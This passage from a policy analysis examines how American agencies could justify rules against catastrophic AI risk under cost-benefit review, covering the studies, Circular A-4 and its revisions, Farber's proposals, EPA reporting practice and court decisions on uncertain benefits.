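But the sum can also be far too high. Suppose underwriters assess 200 scenarios, each with a true probability of 1 in a million, and never give a figure below 1 in 10,000. They would put the total at about 2 percent when it is actually 0.02 percent. Overlapping scenarios would also inflate the total, because the same disaster would count more than once. Carpenter and colleagues expect their procedure to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since underwriters can give implausible scenarios little weight. That works only if underwriters can tell 1 in a million from 1 in 10,000, and their ordinary business gives them little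 practice with AI.

### How far do the studies support each other?

The last column of the table shows how much each policy would have to lower a person's risk, or the chance of catastrophe, for its benefits to equal its costs. The figures for Shulman and Thornley use their cautious inputs. Those for Jones and Sytsma use $10 million per life and no discounting.

| Study and policy | Cost | Probability assumed | Effect assumed | Breakeven reduction |
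|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley: whole package | $400 billion | 1.85% in ten years, from three dangers | 0.1 points | 0.062 points |
| Shulman and Thornley: AI part only | up to $10 billion | About 1% in ten years | No separate figure | 0.0015 points |
| Jones: 1% of GDP a year for ten years | $8,500 per person | 1% (range 0 to 2%) | 0.03 points at main values | 0.085 points |
| Sytsma: no autonomous AI until 2045 | 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP | None | None | 1.0 to 2.4 points |
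| Growiec and Prettner: no transformative AI | Lost growth | Several scenarios | Removes the risk from AI | Depends on η, discounting and growth without AI |

Three papers, by Shulman and Thornley, by Jones, and by Growiec and Prettner, conclude that society spends too little on preventing a catastrophe from AI, but they did not reach that conclusion independently. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers published in 2024, and Shulman and Thornley cite one from 2022, which some of the same people ran. Shulman and Thornley take most of their probabilities from Ord's book, Growiec and Prettner take their definition of existential risk from it, and Jones cites it and thanks Ord for comments. Jones also cites the other two papers, and Growiec and Prettner thank Jones. If Ord or the surveys exaggerate the danger, the mistake could affect all three papers.

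The calculations by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones also share a basic argument. American agencies put a high price on lives, and a catastrophe could kill nearly everyone, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. Anyone who accepts that price and a 1 percent risk will calculate a large benefit from reducing the risk, so the second paper's result adds little support to the first.

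An agency can test how much the two papers' conclusions depend on a shared mistake by changing the same input in both. Suppose both overestimate the effect of spending by a factor of ten. The benefit in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation is then $65 billion, far below the $400 billion cost, while the benefit in their preferred calculation is about $800 billion, still above the cost. At Jones's main values, the benefit of spending 1 percent of GDP is already below the cost once the cost covers all ten years, and it would fall much further below.

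The COVID-19 comparison for the pandemic measures relies less on these shared sources because it starts from how often such pandemics have occurred, but it does not help with AI. For AI, the least shared input is the effect of spending, where Shulman and Thornley's estimate differs from Jones's about twentyfold. An agency that wants better support for its decision should pay for evidence on this effect, for example from controlled trials of whether a given safety measure stops AI systems from doing harm.

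## Will agencies and courts accept a range as a reason to act?

An American agency that wants to act on a range must satisfy OIRA, which examines the analysis before the agency publishes the rule, and may later have to defend its reasons in court. OIRA works from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is now in force.

### What Circular A-4 asks for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, accepted in 2003 that agencies often lack a single number. It asks different things of them depending on what they know and how large the rule is.

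- If an agency can estimate a probability distribution, it should report the expected value as well as the range.
- If the rule's economic effects reach $1 billion a year, the agency should analyse the uncertainty formally, and it may draw on expert judgement to do so.
- If the science can't support a distribution, the agency should describe costs and benefits in several plausible scenarios and give the evidence behind each.
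- If important benefits have no money value, the agency should do a breakeven analysis.

When uncertainty could change the conclusion about net benefits, OMB wants agencies to consider doing more research before making the rule, especially if the rule requires large or irreversible investments. OMB also wants them to weigh the value of that research against the cost of delay.

The audit rule fits this guidance well. The agency could present the low and high cases as scenarios, give no probability for either, and show that the rule's benefits exceed its costs in both. The audits cost at most $4 million a year, but their benefits could be anywhere from $5 million to $10 billion, so the agency may not know whether the rule reaches the $100 million a year at which OIRA requires a full analysis.

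The licensing rule would be harder to justify. It costs $2 to $6 billion a year, so OMB would expect a formal analysis of the uncertainty, and the agency would need probabilities or a good explanation of why it has none. The uncertainty also changes the conclusion, so the guidance favours more research, particularly if firms have to pay the whole cost at the start.

Farber complains that OMB told agencies to present scenarios without explaining how to construct them or what to do with the results. An agency could follow the circular exactly in setting out the low and high cases for licensing and still have no basis for choosing a rule, since maximin, minimax regret and averaging can each favor a different one. OMB's only general instruction on how to choose is to assume that society is risk-neutral, which means judging by expected value. An agency may account for risk aversion, as a buyer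 of insurance does, but it has to explain why.

### The revision of 2023 and its withdrawal

OMB proposed a revision of its guidance on regulatory analysis in April 2023 and issued the final version that November. Hay and Xie (2023) report in *Circular A-4* that the 91-page draft expanded the guidance on uncertainty and discount rates, among other topics. The lower discount rate probably mattered most for rules against catastrophe. The revision also gave agencies more room to account for risk aversion by replacing an uncertain result with the certain amount that people would find equally good.

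| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main discount rates | 3 and 7 percent | 2 percent |
| Value today of avoiding a $1 trillion loss in 50 years | $228 billion or $34 billion | $372 billion |
| Attitude to risk | Neutral, unless the agency explains otherwise | More room for risk aversion |

The 2003 version lets agencies add a calculation with a lower discount rate when a rule affects future generations, but the main results still use 3 and 7 percent.

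The revision of Circular A-4 lasted little more than a year. In the January 2025 executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, President Trump told OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the text of September 17, 2003. OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15, which it lists under February 12, 2025. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* dates the withdrawal to January, when Trump signed the order. As of July 9, 2026, OMB's list included no newer memorandum on Circular A-4. A March 2026 memorandum sets discount rates, but for Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes.

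Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still supports revising Circular A-4, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

Despite the withdrawal, OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) still requires agencies to assess both benefits and costs and conclude that the benefits justify the costs, for repeals as well as new rules. In October 2025 OMB added a memorandum on speeding up repeals. According to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, OMB encourages agencies to quantify their reasons where they can, but lets qualitative factors such as private liberty and market freedom justify a repeal. If an agency may give weight to liberty without pricing it, it is hard to see why another agency could not do the same for protection from a catastrophe.

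### Farber's proposed text

Farber wrote replacement guidance for benefits and costs whose likelihood nobody can quantify. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) prints it in full. Under his text, an agency facing such an outcome would provide:

1. a statement that it can't quantify the likelihood with reasonable confidence;
2. an explanation of why the outcome matters for the rule;
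3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence;
4. its own evaluation of the possible effects, using theories or methods that scientists generally accept.

An unlikely catastrophe would qualify if the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture". The agency would consult OMB about methods and at least describe alternative scenarios. It could then apply alpha-maxmin, robust decision making or another technique, and explain its choice. It would also have to follow any instruction in the law it was carrying out, such as a requirement for an adequate margin of safety.

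Farber took the four parts from the rules for environmental impact statements, the reports that agencies prepare before decisions such as approving a dam. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, told agencies to analyse the worst case when they lacked important information. It replaced that duty in 1986 with the language Farber uses, partly because the old duty had encouraged speculation. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989. Farber chose this model because agencies and judges already knew it, and because an agency that had to write both documents could reuse much of the material.

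That advantage shrank in 2025, when the council withdrew its regulations, so agencies no longer have to follow the language Farber copied. Judges can still consult decades of decisions about what that language meant, but a new official would have less practice with it than Farber assumed.

For the audit rule, the agency could write that it has no reliable probability, that the rule's benefits exceed its costs at any probability above 0.08 percent, and that recorded accidents support a lower limit of 0.1 percent. A reader would know which claim to check. Forecasts of extinction from AI would be harder to use. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that these forecasts are credible scientific evidence, and an agency would struggle to show that scientists generally accept surveys of forecasters as a way to measure the probability. The agency would be safer starting with evidence about particular systems,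 such as capability tests and incident records, and using the forecasts as a supplement.

Farber also mentions "safe minimum standards", under which an agency first excludes any option known to be dangerous and then compares the rest. A variant sets a maximum probability for a specified disaster. If the agency set that maximum at 6 percent, only licensing would be acceptable in the high case, whatever it costs, because it leaves a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and audits leave 9 percent. In the mixed case, where licensing removes only a tenth of the risk, both rules leave at least a 9 percent chance, so the agency would have no acceptable option. Farber notes that economists dispute whether such standards are valid.

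He suggests that agencies share standard scenarios, as climate researchers do, to save work and make rules comparable. A mistake in a shared scenario would enter every analysis, but agencies could make one less likely by collecting experts' judgements independently before pooling them, which he also recommends.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, published Farber's paper. His text would improve an analysis that an agency had already decided to write. It would not address Livermore's concern, because it would not make an agency start an analysis.

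### Reporting a range or reporting nothing

For decades the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, usually as ranges. It stopped in January 2026 with its *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). The rule limits gas-fired turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants.

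The limits were also looser than those the Biden administration had proposed. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*, the EPA required only new, large turbines that run at more than 45 percent of capacity over a year to use a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Other turbines need only basic combustion controls. Clean Air Task Force's *EPA's final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) calls the standards weak and says they fail to protect health.

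The EPA argued for leaving out the money values because its earlier figures had conveyed more certainty than the science supported. It still estimated the tons of pollution and said that declining to price the health effects did not mean ignoring them. Critics replied that the earlier ranges already expressed the uncertainty. The rule took effect on March 16.

The EPA's worry is reasonable. Studies of fine particles disagree, and the agency used similar methods for rule after rule, so its estimates may share an error. But that is a reason to widen or lower the ranges. The lowest estimate of total benefits for the 2011 mercury rule could have been almost four times too high and the benefits would still have exceeded the costs. A much smaller error would have changed the result for a rule with a thin margin, and nobody can identify such rules without the figures.

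The table compares four ways to report the benefits of an invented rule that costs $50 million a year and prevents 5,000 tons of pollution.

| What the agency publishes about benefits | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| $80 to $300 million | The rule passes on bounds alone |
| $20 to $300 million | The rule passes if benefits exceed $50 million, which is possible but not certain |
| 5,000 tons, no money value | The rule passes if preventing a ton is worth at least $10,000 |
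| Nothing | The rule costs $50 million |

The EPA's new practice resembles the third row. A specialist can still finish the calculation with a value per ton from another source, but an official or journalist who reads only the summary will probably treat the missing value as zero. Compliance costs are uncertain too, so an agency that puts a dollar value only on costs is applying less caution to costs than to benefits.

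OMB itself has sometimes told agencies to leave a number out. *Circular A-4* (2023), a revision since withdrawn, advised agencies not to add the "marginal cost of public funds", the economic harm taxes do by changing people's behaviour, to rules that increase spending. Such a rule usually leaves taxes alone, and including the number could "inappropriately express false certainty" about the rule's effects. The turbine rule is different because the EPA accepts that its rule reduces pollution and doubts only what the reduction is worth, whereas OMB doubted whether the tax effect belonged to the rule.

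In its Green Book, the guidance for appraising government projects and policies, Britain's Treasury asks analysts for "switching values", the levels at which an uncertain input would change the recommendation. It also has them raise early cost estimates to allow for the optimism seen in past projects. Both practices keep the uncertain number in the analysis, where others can challenge it.

### What courts ask for

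Nobody can sue an agency for breaking Circular A-4, because the executive order behind it creates no rights in court. Challengers rely on laws passed by Congress, mainly the Administrative Procedure Act, under which judges set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision on seat belts and airbags, agencies have had to examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem and explain how the facts support their choice. Judges usually accept a disputed model or discount rate if the agency gives a sensible reason for it.

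Courts have also upheld rules meant to prevent disasters when nobody could quantify the benefits. In 2013, in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC*, a federal appeals court upheld a requirement that certain investment funds register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and report data. The industry objected that the commission had not quantified the benefit of preventing financial crises. The court answered that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable" and found the commission's qualitative discussion sufficient. Sunstein has speculated that even a $600 million rule against financial crises could survive with a similar justification.

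An agency is more likely to lose in court if it gives numbers for some uncertain effects and none for others. *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008) concerned fuel economy standards for light trucks. The agency had used costs and benefits to decide how strict the standards should be, but gave no value to reducing carbon dioxide because published estimates varied so widely. The court agreed that there was a range, but wrote that the value "is certainly not zero". It also pointed out that the agency had put a dollar value on other uncertain effects, including noise and congestion. The court sent the standards back to the agency, but did not say which value in the range was right. Two years later, a group of agencies settled on the common carbon figure and range described in the first section.

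In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when estimating the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, that buried waste would release nothing after the site was sealed. The Court upheld this estimate of zero because the commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and had deliberately overstated other releases in the same table. It added that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency can therefore use zero if it explains the choice and allows for the error elsewhere, which the highway agency had not done.

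A challenge to the EPA's treatment of health benefits would have to address both decisions. The highway agency had set its standards by weighing costs against benefits in dollars. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider cost when it sets turbine standards but doesn't require that comparison, so the EPA could argue that the missing dollar values for health did not determine its limits. Challengers could answer that it relied on dollar figures for costs but refused to use them for health. That argument would be stronger the more the costs influenced the limits.

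Courts have been less forgiving when a rule's costs far exceeded its quantified benefits. In 1989 the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, at a cost of $450 to $800 million, and estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an appeals court struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits can decide a close case, but not that they can outweigh a large difference between costs and quantified benefits.

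The asbestos ban was also weak because it grouped products with very different costs per life saved. The cost was roughly $2 to $5 million across all products, but $43 to $76 million for asbestos pipe. The court also objected that the EPA had compared a ban with no new rule without properly considering anything in between. The law required the least burdensome adequate measure, and the court reviewed the evidence more strictly than usual. Even without those conditions, an agency that compared licensing with no rule and ignored audits would invite the same objection. The EPA did not ban the main remaining type of asbestos until 2024.

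### After Chevron

From 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, under the Chevron doctrine. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may consider the agency's view.

The end of *Chevron* mainly affects whether an agency may regulate at all. The Court left the "arbitrary and capricious" test in place, and under that test judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy. An agency's range for a probability is a finding of fact, so the change does not by itself make judges less willing to accept it. But judges would now settle any disagreement about whether a law on "unreasonable risk" covers a catastrophe with no known probability.

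The Court also applied the "arbitrary and capricious" test strictly in the same week in *Ohio v. EPA*, when it suspended a plan to reduce pollution that crosses state borders. The EPA had calculated cost-effective limits for a group of 23 states, and commenters asked whether those limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. Five of the nine justices thought the EPA had probably not answered adequately. It might have done so by testing how the result changed with fewer states. An agency that publishes only a point estimate can face the same kind of question about every assumption behind it. If it has also reported which changes in those assumptions would alter its conclusion, much of the answer is already in the record.

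### A federal rule on AI

The record of past rules suggests that cost-benefit review alone would be unlikely to stop a federal agency from adopting the audit rule or the licensing rule for companies that develop advanced AI. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, for various reasons, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 percent. Some agencies write the analysis after they have settled the rule, and many analyses are too thin for OIRA to judge from them how strict the rule should be. OIRA also has little power to hold up a rule that the president wants.

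OIRA is more likely to change a narrow technical rule than a broad one, because analysts can compare its versions in detail. For example, if a rule required companies to test their systems for a list of dangerous abilities, OIRA might ask what each test costs and adds, and remove some. The agency could prepare by repeating the breakeven calculation for each test, as with the stricter version of the audits. A broad duty to develop AI safely would be harder for OIRA to trim, but also harder to defend with numbers.

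Companies or states challenge nearly every major rule in court, and agencies lose roughly 30 percent of these cases. By one count, the first Trump administration lost about 90 percent of the time. Judges decide most cases on procedure or legal authority and examine the substance of the economic analysis in only a few. That could change if judges become stricter, and some analyses are bad enough to fail under any standard. For example, the first Trump administration's analysis supporting weaker emission limits on cars implied that lower car prices would reduce demand.

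Legal authority would be the larger obstacle for licensing. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a question of great economic and political importance. A $60 billion licensing system for a whole industry would very likely raise such a question, and evidence about the probability of catastrophe can't substitute for that permission. Audits that cost at most $40 million over ten years are less likely to raise that problem, though the agency would still need legal authority to require them.

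With that law, the agency would have a reasonable case for the audits if it put evidence for each of its lower limits in the record. The ranges alone would not justify licensing. A court might accept licensing as a precaution, especially under a law that calls for a margin of safety, but the agency would have to explain why avoiding the extra risk that audits leave was worth possibly wasting $60 billion.

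The current limits on new regulation could stop even the audits. Trump's order of January 2025 told agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to keep the total cost of that year's new rules, after savings from repeals, well below zero. An agency under such a limit would have to find savings to offset the $40 million that the audits might cost. Benefits don't count towards the total, so the agency would get no credit for preventing a catastrophe, whether the benefit was $50 million or $100 billion. The order exempts national security rules, so an AI rule's chances might depend less on the width of its ranges than on whether OMB agreed to put it in that category.
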